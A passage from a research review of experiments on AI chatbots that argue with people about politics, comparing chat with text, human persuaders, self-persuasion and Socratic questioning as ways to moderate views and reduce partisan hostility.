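*Study finds a specific emotional route from feeling humanized to political compromise* (Dolan, 2026) reports on five experiments in three countries. Participants read posts that described their own party's supporters either as sophisticated or as brutes. Those who read the flattering posts were more open to negotiation and compromise. The researchers attribute this mainly to reduced disgust rather than to less anger or more empathy.

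Correcting false beliefs doesn't always help, however. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), an article on Phys.org, covers research by Sean Westwood and colleagues on how much Americans think the other party supports undemocratic practices and political violence. Correcting these beliefs did not reduce polarization. Each person's beliefs also varied a great deal over time, far more than the other attitudes the researchers tracked. If a belief changes while hostility stays steady, the belief probably isn't what sustains it.

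Mata's and Westwood's results are compatible. Mata and colleagues corrected a belief about whether opponents would listen, which affects whether a conversation is worth having, and measured people's willingness to have one. Westwood and colleagues corrected a different belief and looked for a change in polarization. A person can learn that an opponent is willing to listen and still dislike them.

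### What a chatbot spares people

Zhu and colleagues argue that citizens have few accessible, structured opportunities to engage with opposing views, and that AI dialogue partners could provide them on a large scale. A chatbot also removes much of what people dread about political disagreement. It has no feelings to hurt, it won't tell mutual friends what someone said, and people can leave whenever they like. If the conversation stays private, nobody on their own side needs to know about it.

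The idea that people feel less judged by a machine is inferred from what they fear about human opponents, and testing it takes a direct comparison. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* asked participants whether the responses they had received undermined their sense of self-worth or tried to force an opinion on them, with some questions referring to "the AI" and others to "the other person". It concluded that chatbots weakened people's beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it. If participants did feel less judged by a machine, this was not enough to give it an overall advantage.

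People might also lose something by typing to a machine. The good conversations in Wald and colleagues' experiments took place face to face or on video. The researchers warn that text often lacks the social forces that made those conversations go well, and they advise people who want to connect with an opponent to rely on speaking and listening. A chatbot that answers each point is more like a conversation partner than a video is, but most exercises so far have used typed text.

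### Is an opposing view easier to hear from an AI?

Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek ran four experiments to test whether people are more receptive to an argument if they believe an AI produced it. Walsh (2025) describes the experiments in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, written for Stanford's business school. Participants read a message that argued against their position on a policy issue. For instance, someone who favored vaccines read a case against vaccination. The researchers prepared the messages themselves and gave everyone the same text, but told some participants that it came from people and others that it came from an AI.

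People who thought an AI had written the argument were more receptive to it in the first two experiments, more willing to share it and look for more information about it in the third, and felt less animosity toward the opposing side in the fourth. Only the label differed, so better writing can't explain the results.

Tormala suggests that an AI partner helps because people believe it isn't trying to persuade them, is less biased than a person, and has access to more information. They assume that a human opponent is uninformed and merely wants to win, so they stop listening. This resembles Mercier and Sperber's account of how people check whether to trust a speaker. Someone who doesn't suspect an ulterior motive has less reason to dismiss an argument before considering it.

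The experiments used single messages, not conversations. An exercise could weaken some of these beliefs because the chatbot argues for a side, even if it has no stake in the outcome. Someone who has heard it defend the same position for 15 minutes may no longer consider it neutral, and a chatbot that presents itself as a Republican or a Democrat would presumably seem less neutral from the start.

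The trust may also be misplaced. Tormala points out that people could become more receptive to an AI's arguments whether or not the arguments are accurate. In a separate study that Walsh describes, Robb Willer and colleagues showed people policy arguments written by humans or by an AI without saying which. The two were about equally persuasive, and both had the strongest effect on people who already agreed with them. An AI can therefore entrench opinions as easily as it can open minds, depending on what its operators ask it to argue.

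Other studies found no advantage for an AI source, or even a disadvantage:

- Ji and Zhang, whose work *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews, found that labeling a correction of health misinformation as AI-written made it less persuasive. Strong arguments made up for part of the loss.
- Esther Boissin and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew that they were talking to one, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.
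- *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and the US, varied the counterarguments that people received on the issue most important to them. Arguments based on evidence made people more open to other views than emotional ones did, and a respectful tone also helped. It made no significant difference whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or of the opposing one.

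The last of these results fits poorly with Tormala's explanation. If people tune out opponents because they assume opponents are biased, the same argument should do worse when it comes from the other party. The experiment suggests that the quality and tone of an argument can matter more than who makes it, but it doesn't refute Lu, Tormala and Duhachek because it didn't compare a human source with an AI.

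The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The studies of misinformation and conspiracy theories concern factual claims, where people may want a credible expert. Lu and colleagues asked about policy, where people may be more suspicious of a human's motives. They also measured willingness to listen, which is the aim of an open-mindedness exercise, rather than change of belief. An AI label might make people more willing to hear an argument without making the argument more convincing.

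### The picture of human opponents

Wald and colleagues argue that people overestimate how unpleasant a disagreement will be because they don't have the conversations that would show otherwise. A pleasant argument with a chatbot may not substitute for those conversations. The woman in the voting-by-mail example learned that there are decent reasons to disagree with her, but not whether her neighbor, who opposes voting by mail, would listen to her politely or thinks she is a fool. She might even conclude that machines argue more reasonably than people, and become less inclined to talk to the neighbor.

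In Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's fourth experiment, people felt less hostile toward human opponents after reading an argument they attributed to an AI, which partly answers this objection. Hruschka and Appel (2026) offer more direct evidence from experiments in which people argued with a chatbot that took the opposing side. When the chatbot showed more conversational receptiveness and listened actively, people felt warmer toward human opponents afterwards and were more willing to talk with people who disagreed with them, as well as with other AIs.

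The study compared a more receptive chatbot with a less receptive one, so the result shows that a chatbot's manner affects people's attitudes toward humans, but not that arguing with a chatbot works as well as meeting a human opponent. The study also measured only stated willingness to talk, and someone who says in a survey that they are willing may still change the subject when a real opponent brings up politics.

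Designers could address the false picture by ending the exercise with accurate information about how willing real opponents say they are to listen. Mata and colleagues' results suggest that this would make participants more willing to talk to their opponents, though Westwood and colleagues' results are a reason not to count on it making participants less hostile.

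## Does talking to an AI moderate political views?

People who have a short conversation with an AI that argues against their position usually move slightly toward the middle or the other side. In most experiments the average shift is between 3 and 10 points on a 100-point scale, though the average can be that large even when most people don't move at all. Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself contributes, because people who only read the arguments sometimes move just as far.

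### A chatbot with prewritten answers

Discussion persuades people better than a one-way message, but every discussion needs a second person. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) tried to replace that person with a chatbot about genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Participants picked the arguments most relevant to them, and the chatbot gave rebuttals the researchers had written in advance.

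The researchers compared the chatbot with three kinds of text. A message about the scientific consensus that GMOs are safe made people's attitudes more positive than a control message did. Rebuttals of the most common objections had a much larger effect, especially on the people most hostile to GMOs. It made no detectable difference whether people chose among the rebuttals in the chatbot or saw them all at once.

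This supports the argumentative theory's claim that people respond to good arguments, but not its claim that they need an exchange to do so. However, choosing among prewritten arguments is much more limited than a real discussion, and people might gain more from a partner that can answer whatever they say.

### Six minutes on aid to Ukraine

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 811 Americans gave their views on US support for Ukraine on a 7-point scale, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win (7). Walter treated the midpoint, keeping support at its current level, as the moderate position and excluded people who already held it. Everyone else could chat for six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received their initial answer but no other information about them.

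Walter instructed the chatbot to use a list of fact-checked arguments to move a randomly chosen half of the participants to the midpoint rather than the opposite side. People who wanted less support got reasons to maintain it, and people who wanted more got reasons not to increase it. The arguments for maintaining support put US aid at about 0.35% of GDP, under the heading "We don't pay all that much". The arguments against increasing it put aid at about $175 billion, under "We pay a lot". Both figures may be correct because they count different kinds of aid, but a chatbot following its instructions would give each person only one of them.

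Afterwards, 33% of the treatment group had moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group. Most people in both groups did not change their answer (62% and 84%), and a few moved further away (5% and 7%). On average, the chatbot reduced people's distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than the control chatbot did (d = 0.42). It worked about equally well on liberals and conservatives, and Walter still detected an effect a month later.

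Walter describes this as a cut in polarization of about 20 percentage points. Distance from the midpoint runs from 0 to 3 points on this scale, so the figure most likely means about a fifth of the distance people started with. Walter also measured the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative, which shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, but hardly changed in the control group.

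The control group may make these results look better than they are. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to give people facts that supported their side, so that they would feel "validated in their opinions", become more confident and not change their minds. Both groups discussed Ukraine so that any difference would come from the persuasion and not from thinking about the subject. A chatbot that discussed the war without taking a view would have served that purpose better.

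The validation doesn't seem to have made the control group more extreme, since only 7% of them moved away from the midpoint. But without it, some might have moved toward the midpoint, as people with strong views did in Wald and colleagues' experiment even after only exchanging videos. The persuading chatbot's true effect is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 0.39 points, though it is hard to say by how much.

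People also enjoyed talking to the validating chatbot more, trusted it more and felt that it addressed their concerns better, although they learned less from it. Organizers who judge an open-mindedness exercise by user ratings therefore risk choosing the version that leaves opinions unchanged.

### An AI, a paid human and a list of arguments

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, compared the AI with other ways of delivering the same arguments. Participants rated the statement that the US should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, and Walter again excluded anyone in the middle. Of three groups of about 280 people each, one chatted with GPT-4o. Another chatted with a person from the opposite side of the scale, who had instructions to move them toward the midpoint without lying or revealing this goal, and who earned a $1 bonus for succeeding. The third read a list of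 five arguments for immigration and five against, which the AI and the human persuaders could also use.

All three groups moved closer to the midpoint, by roughly 10 percentage points in Walter's terms, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The shift was largest for the text and smallest for the human persuaders, whose effect was not significant on its own (p = 0.143).

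Walter concludes that the AI was as effective as the alternatives. But this experiment had no untreated group, so some of the 10 points may come from the same drift toward the middle, which would affect all three groups.

People enjoyed the AI more than either alternative and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better. Neither enjoyment nor this feeling predicted who changed their mind once Walter controlled for trust in the source, how much people felt they had learned, and how much they reinterpreted what they already knew. The role of learning is uncertain, because people who reported learning more ended up further from the midpoint in another of Walter's analyses.

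The human persuaders also moved 0.12 points toward the midpoint, but they ended up understanding their opponents less and feeling slightly colder toward them. Trying to win someone over for a dollar is different from trying to understand them, so these results may not apply well to ordinary conversations between people. They do suggest an advantage to using an AI partner, since nobody has to play the persuader.

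### Four ways to make the same case

Walter's text came from a fixed list, whereas Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 write everything. This let them separate customization (fitting the argument to the person) from elaboration (psychologists' term for thinking hard about an argument), both of which are supposed to make a conversation persuasive.

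They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on how far teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy, in which it asked questions that drew out the person's own doubts and offered no new arguments.

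The effects did not increase in that order, contrary to what the researchers expected. The treatments generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. Motivational interviewing, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

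Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize the core argument each person had received, and the summaries overlapped heavily across conditions. People in different conditions got much the same argument in different formats, as in the GMO experiment and Walter's second experiment.

### When conversation does better

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, found that talking with an AI changed people's political views more than reading a message by one. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 language models. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by an AI, and others talked with one for nine minutes on average. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved people 2.9 percentage points further toward the AI's position than the message did, or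 41% more. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the message moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this contrasts sharply with smaller studies. Sample size may explain part of the contrast. If conversation also had a 40% advantage in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the difference would be only 1 to 1.6 points. Their samples were too small to detect that reliably, and Walter's groups were even smaller.

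A second explanation is the amount of information. The table sets out what each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Text | Conversation | Did conversation move people further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and colleagues | List of rebuttals about GMOs | Chatbot offering the same rebuttals | No evidence of it |
| Walter, second experiment | List of ten arguments on immigration | AI chat drawing on the same list | No |
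| Argyle and colleagues | One message by GPT-4 | Six turns making much the same case | Not clearly |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 200 words by an AI | About seven turns, free to add facts | Yes, by 41% to 52% |

Conversation had a clear advantage only where it could include much more material than the text. Other results from the 2025 experiments fit the idea that the extra information made the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the prompts and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which offered no new information, did poorly.

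One of Walter's findings seems to contradict this. In the AI chats on immigration, people who received more arguments moved less toward the midpoint, which Walter takes to mean that the chatbot argued too much. But the causation may run the other way. The immigration chatbot worked like the one in the Ukraine experiment, which Walter had told to stop only once the person was convinced, so stubborn participants probably received more arguments.

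The back-and-forth may still add something. To find out, researchers would have to compare a nine-minute conversation with a nine-minute text containing the same facts, in a sample large enough to detect a difference of a point or two. People might also not finish the text, whereas participants in the 2025 experiments stayed in the conversation for an average of seven turns, even though they could have left after two without losing any pay.

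Conversation can also change how people feel about a subject without adding any facts. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five arguments for recycling or public transit as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. People rated the chatbot best, and it made the topic seem more important to them. But people misjudged how much they had learned. Game players rated their own learning lower than essay readers did, yet scored higher on a quiz the next day.

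### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. Like Walter, it found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders, who performed almost equally well (g = 0.02). However, results varied widely between studies, and the models tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, are all now outdated.

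Newer models are more persuasive than expert humans, at least in typed conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and humans argue for the same positions on UK policy. The humans included the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The AI moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

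The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap only slightly. In the first study, the debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, which again suggests that its advantage lies in how much it can say.

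Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. But an open-mindedness exercise does not aim to win people over, and switching sides in 15 minutes does not necessarily make someone more moderate or open-minded. Short replies from the AI would reduce the pressure to switch and leave participants more room to think.

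### How far people move, and how sure they remain

The effect of a conversation also depends on how settled people's views are. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) chose universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, as the topic of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. One conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's position moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a 5-point scale. On a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the shift would have been equivalent to 21 percentage points.

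The control group chatted about autumn, so this result avoids the problem with Walter's control group. But the rest of the experiment is a reason for caution about ordinary use. Another group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that slipped arguments about basic income into everyday conversations where they fitted, and their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

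People can also keep their position but hold it less firmly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which was told to strengthen their view, weaken it or discuss something non-political. People became less confident when GPT-4 challenged them but no more confident when it supported them, and the drop was still present up to 21 days later. A conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appears to describe the same project and puts the drop at about 4 percentage points.

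One possible reason for the asymmetry is that people who already feel sure of an opinion have little room to become surer. The result is also some evidence that the validating chatbot in Walter's first experiment did not greatly distort the comparison. But it doesn't rule out that AI can entrench opinions. Willer and colleagues' results suggested that it can, and they measured support for a policy rather than confidence.

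Lower confidence is arguably closer to the aim of an open-mindedness exercise than a changed position. A person who still favors voting by mail but is less certain about it has more reason to listen to the next objection. Whether the loss of confidence is good depends on how sound the challenge was, which a questionnaire about confidence can't measure.

### Moderate views, unchanged feelings

Moving toward opponents' views does not reliably make people think better of them. In the Ukraine experiment, the persuading chatbot made people report understanding their opponents better, but did not make them feel warmer toward those opponents or see them as sharing their moral values. In the immigration experiment, the AI raised agreement that opponents share one's moral values by about 3 points out of 100, but had no significant effect on understanding.

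Argyle and colleagues asked whether people saw their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, which they call democratic reciprocity. Democratic reciprocity increased significantly only in the two conversations about classrooms. They suggest this may be because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity in those conversations, which made respect for others part of the message. The same team had earlier used AI to improve the tone of political conversations, and participants' respect for opponents increased even when nobody's position changed. Both results fit Farag and colleagues' distinction between persuading people and opening their minds.

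Simpler methods can reduce hostility between parties. Walter cites a 2024 study in which Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 interventions against antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity. Several significantly reduced animosity, and the most effective was a short video, identical for everyone. Walter regards the lack of personalization as a limitation. But the video's success also challenges the case for AI conversations, because a video requires no typing and its makers know exactly what everyone will see. An AI partner that persuades people to moderate their views but leaves their feelings unchanged has not matched the video's effect on animosity, although Walter did not compare the two directly.

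### Correcting a false belief

Some of the largest effects come from conversations with a different aim, reducing belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI dialogues. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)* attributes the success of Costello and colleagues' original experiment to the chatbot acknowledging people's own reasons and then answering them with facts.

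Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, applied the method to 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Each described a specific claim, and an AI fact-checked it. One version of the AI tailored its reply to the information the person relied on, and the other to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Confidence fell most among people who had believed the claim most strongly.

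The midpoint has no special merit in these conversations. Someone who comes to only half believe that fraud decided an election is less mistaken than before, but isn't a moderate. The AI also acts as a fact-checker rather than an opponent, so a drop in belief, as in Costello and colleagues' experiment, doesn't show what people think of the other side. These results also don't settle whether people need a conversation, because they compare it with a bare statement that someone is wrong, which is much weaker than a well-argued fact-check.

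## Should people argue for their own view or against it?

In most of the persuasion experiments, people could defend their existing views while the AI argued against them. A designer could instead ask people to argue against their own views. When Zhu and colleagues tested both versions with a chatbot, people who argued for their own view became less polarized in the short run, although decades of research suggest that arguing against it, known as counter-attitudinal advocacy, should change people more and for longer. There is weak evidence that arguing for the other side helps later.

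### The case for arguing against oneself

In self-persuasion, people come up with the arguments that change their own minds. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, gives three reasons why this should work better than supplying the arguments. People are less likely to notice and correct for an influence that comes from their own heads. They don't feel that anyone is limiting their freedom to choose, so they have nothing to resist. They also tailor the message to themselves by picking the reasons they find most compelling.

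If the woman in the voting-by-mail example had to argue against voting by mail, she could choose the objection that troubles her most. A chatbot can only guess whether that is privacy, cost or late ballots. If she once waited three weeks for a replacement ballot, she would start with that, and she could hardly dismiss her own experience as propaganda.

Self-persuasion can also persist after people hear opposing arguments. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), the study of competitive debaters, reports that the debaters' confidence in their assigned side persisted through a one-hour exchange of arguments. Offering ten times as much money for accurate answers did not remove the effect either, although the effect was smaller than in laboratory studies.

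However, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that people's own arguments lose their advantage as they become harder to think of. Most people have had little practice at arguing against their own opinions, and someone who struggles to find a second reason may conclude that there isn't one. The result also depends on the audience. Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012), in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, compared people who argued to convince others with people who argued to convince themselves, and found that the effect depended on how much effort they expected the task to take.

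*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,734 people in total, in which those who took the perspective of someone with the opposing view became less receptive to that view. Generating arguments for it also changed their attitudes less. This happens because people who imagine an opponent produce arguments that appeal to the opponent's values rather than their own. According to a summary by the IPR Behavioral Insights Research Center, perspective-taking can help if the imagined person shares one's values but disagrees on the issue. The woman in the example, who cares about nurses and shift workers, might therefore be persuaded more by imagining a union organizer who worries that employers will pressure staff over their ballots than by imagining someone who distrusts elections altogether.

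### Putting both versions to the test

Zhu and colleagues predicted that counter-attitudinal advocacy would do better. Their experiment included 527 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats, of whom 469 talked with the chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers varied three features of the chat, which produced eight versions:

- **Side:** people argued either for their own view or against it.
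- **Style:** the chatbot either debated or discussed. In a debate, it used phrases like "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it used phrases like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground without necessarily giving way.
- **Bonus:** the chatbot offered some people £1 for changing its mind in a debate or showing it its blind spots in a discussion.

Fourteen days later, participants could return for a second session with the same task and a new topic. The first session covered voting by mail, federal health policies, labor unions, and oil and gas drilling. The second session's topics included the war in Ukraine and the expansion of the Supreme Court.

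The researchers presented the chat as a role-playing game that would collect diverse opinions for training AI, and revealed its real purpose only at the end.

The chatbot always opposed the side a person had to argue, so people who defended their own view heard the opposing case from the chatbot. People who argued against their own view had to come up with the opposing case themselves, while the chatbot defended what they believed. Essay writers dealt with only one side because nobody answered them.

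### The results immediately after the chat

The main outcome was the gap between how people judged those who agreed with them on the issue and those who disagreed. This gap shrank more among people who defended their own view than among those who argued against it (d = 0.21). The opinions of people who defended their own view also moved further toward the other side (d = 0.20). Both differences are small. The average person who defended their own view improved more than did about 58% of those who argued against theirs.

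The result for feelings is the most trustworthy in the study. It comes from comparing two large groups that both talked with the chatbot, and the researchers had named this outcome as primary before collecting data. It also contradicts their prediction, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain it.

The table shows the chatbot's effect relative to that of an essay for the same side, which helps explain the results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

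| Outcome | Arguing for one's own view | Arguing against one's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in feelings | Shrank more with the chatbot (d = 0.33, p = 0.058) | No clear difference (d = 0.08, p = 0.681) |
| Opinion on the issue | Moved further with the chatbot (d = 0.43, p = 0.017) | Moved no further with the chatbot |
| State empathy | Higher with the chatbot (d = 0.74, p < 0.001) | Lower with the chatbot (d = 0.53, p = 0.024) |

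The side the chatbot argues for may explain this pattern. An essay defending the writer's own view contains opposing arguments only if the writer raises them, so a chatbot that supplies some adds a lot. Someone writing for the other side spends the whole time on the opposing case, and a chatbot that keeps interrupting with good arguments for the writer's real opinion pulls their attention back to it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who saw a knowledgeable chatbot eloquently defend their true view felt less need to reconsider it.

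Playing devil's advocate may have helped less in Zhu and colleagues' study than it does in classrooms because the chatbot was so eloquent. Students usually argue with other students. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the AI wrote more than five times as much per reply as elite debaters did. A chatbot that answered in two sentences might leave devil's advocates more room to take their own arguments seriously, but Zhu and colleagues did not vary the length of its replies. The difference may also be partly because 17.3% of the people told to argue against their own view did not do so.

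People who defended their own view warmed to their opponents more than people who argued against their own view did, and persuasion by the chatbot explains only part of the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, changes of opinion could account for 15% of it, though this is a rough estimate because the analysis relies on correlations. The researchers suggest that the rest might come from the chatbot's receptive manner or from correcting stereotypes about opponents.

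### No general advantage for the AI

Zhu and colleagues pooled all eight versions of the chat, compared them with the essays, and found no overall benefit from the AI for feelings toward opponents or for state empathy. For empathy, this is mostly because a large gain on one side (0.74) and a large loss on the other (−0.53) nearly cancel out, averaging about 0.1 when weighted equally. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular exercise, but it does show that adding a chatbot to an argument doesn't automatically improve it.

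The experiment doesn't show that the AI has no benefit. Judging by the reported p-values, it could reliably detect only differences between the chatbot and the essay of at least about half a standard deviation in either direction. The gain of 0.33 in feelings among people who defended their own view is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice that size. Zhu and colleagues put most participants into the AI groups because they mainly wanted to compare versions of the chat.

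The essay was also a demanding alternative to the chat. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the mental effort at 6.4 for the essay and 7.0 for the chat. The AI might have looked better compared with a less taxing activity, such as chatting about a holiday. But Zhu and colleagues' comparison is the useful one for an organizer who could simply ask people to write an essay.

### Debate, discussion and money

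Debating did not make people who were defending their own view dig in, though the researchers had worried it would. Their gap in feelings fell by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and by 0.27 after a discussion, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Whether the conversation was a discussion or a debate made more difference for people who argued against their own view. Their gap in feelings was smaller after a discussion than after a debate (d = 0.26), as the researchers had predicted. Discussion also led to higher state empathy (d = 0.27), trait empathy (d = 0.25) and support for democratic norms (d = 0.26).

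Zhu and colleagues had expected cooperation to make people feel emotionally safe. Another possible reason is that a debating chatbot defends a devil's advocate's real opinion without hinting that it might have weaknesses, while a chatbot that asks what it is missing suggests that the opinion may have gaps. Whatever the reason, a discussion seems better than a debate if people must argue against their own view.

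The £1 bonus did not improve feelings toward opponents, although the researchers had expected it to help people who argued against their own view. It did raise those people's state empathy (d = 0.28). In debates, it also led people on both sides to report reflecting more critically (d = 0.70). The researchers note that their base pay of about £18 an hour may have made the bonus seem small.

### Empathy that rose later

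Arguing against one's own view may have had a delayed benefit. Zhu and colleagues measured trait empathy, the lasting kind, at the beginning and end of both sessions. People who defended their own view gained 0.44 points during the first session, with no further rise afterwards. Those who argued against their own view showed no significant change during either session, but gained 0.58 points in the two weeks between them (d = 0.17).

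The researchers compare this to the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive some time after people receive it. The effect requires a discounting cue, something that makes people distrust the message at first. For example, a reader may find an article on energy policy convincing until she learns that an oil company paid for it. A month later, she remembers the argument but has forgotten who paid, and her opinion shifts toward the article's view.

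In Zhu and colleagues' version, the message is the arguments participants came up with against their own view, and the discounting cue is the chatbot's polished defense of what they really believed. That defense keeps participants from taking their own arguments seriously during the chat, but they forget it sooner than the arguments, which then begin to have an effect. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have kept thinking about the arguments once the discomfort of making them had faded.

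Zhu and colleagues cite studies of socially desirable behavior, including *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, to support the idea that people's own arguments have lasting effects. They read these studies as showing that arguments from others are easier to understand, but that people who come up with their own process them more deeply and consider the behavior more important. However, few people object to such behavior, so the participants did not have to argue against a political conviction.

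The evidence for a delayed benefit is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers tested four time periods for each of the two sides without adjusting the p-values for eight tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. This figure is approximate because the periods overlap. The delayed rise had a p-value of 0.029, while a standard correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

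Trait empathy rose more among people who argued against their own view with the chatbot than among those who did so in an essay, but the comparison included only ten essay writers, so one or two unusual people could have produced the difference. The rise also did not clearly last, because the change from the start of the first session to the end of the second was not statistically significant.

Even if the rise is real, it isn't clear that the sleeper effect explains it. A sleeper effect should change people's opinion on the issue they argued about, but Zhu and colleagues observed a change in a general disposition that they describe as stable over time. The second session used a new topic, so they could have missed a delayed change in feelings toward opponents on the original issue.

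The sleeper effect is also "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate", according to *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988). *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies and found that people became more persuaded over time if both the message and the discounting cue had made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger if people were able or motivated to think about the message, and if the discounting cue came after the message.

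Zhu and colleagues' chats only partly met these conditions. The chatbot stated its position before participants wrote anything and then replied to their arguments, so the supposed cue came both before and after the message. Little changed during the session, which also makes it doubtful that participants' own arguments made a strong impression at first.

Researchers could test this better by bringing back a few hundred people from each group after two weeks, asking about the original issue, and checking which arguments they remembered. If the sleeper account is right, people should remember their own arguments better than the chatbot's. If people simply kept thinking about the opposing case, those who wrote an essay for the other side should also show a delayed gain.

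### Asking people for their own reasons

A chatbot can also leave all the arguing to the person. In a Socratic dialogue, it asks open questions about their position and gives no answers or opinions. It might ask the woman in the example why convenience should count for more than secrecy, or which voters she has in mind.

Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, tested this in two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total. The first asked whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. According to the plan that Braley and colleagues (2025) registered as *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, there were five groups:

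- one answered a chatbot's Socratic questions
- one wrote a paragraph in support of their own view, without AI
- one talked with a chatbot that helped them notice and manage their feelings about the topic
- one used a chatbot that only corrected their grammar and style
- one waited for two minutes, which is about how long the researchers expected the dialogue or the paragraph to take.

Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than the paragraph, the talk about feelings or the grammar correction did. The second experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID, compared Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more to causes associated with the other party, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire rating.

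This result is surprising if arguing for one's own view entrenches it. People in the Socratic group and people who wrote a paragraph both gave reasons for what they already believed, and neither group received a counterargument. The difference was that the chatbot asked questions. The registered plan focused on improving the quality of people's arguments, but Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts suggests that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, rather than because they argued better. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) concludes that encouraging humility through self-reflection may do more than supplying better arguments.

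However, Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which also asked questions without offering new arguments, was often their weakest treatment. The findings may differ because the people who moderated their views most in Enríquez's study had been unsure of their position, tended to follow cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party. The effect in that study was also largest on abortion, the topic on which the parties already agreed most. Questions may work better on people who do not hold their extreme positions very firmly.

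Zhu and colleagues think that people who defended their own view became less polarized partly because the chatbot presented them with opposing arguments. Enríquez's experiments show that people can moderate their positions without hearing opposing arguments. Participants in the Socratic group, where the chatbot asked questions, felt as much in control as those in the other groups. But the results don't establish that questions would also make people feel more positively about their opponents. A direct comparison between a chatbot that rebuts and one that only asks questions would help designers, because a chatbot that makes no claims about the issue has fewer opportunities to mislead people.

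### Passing as an opponent

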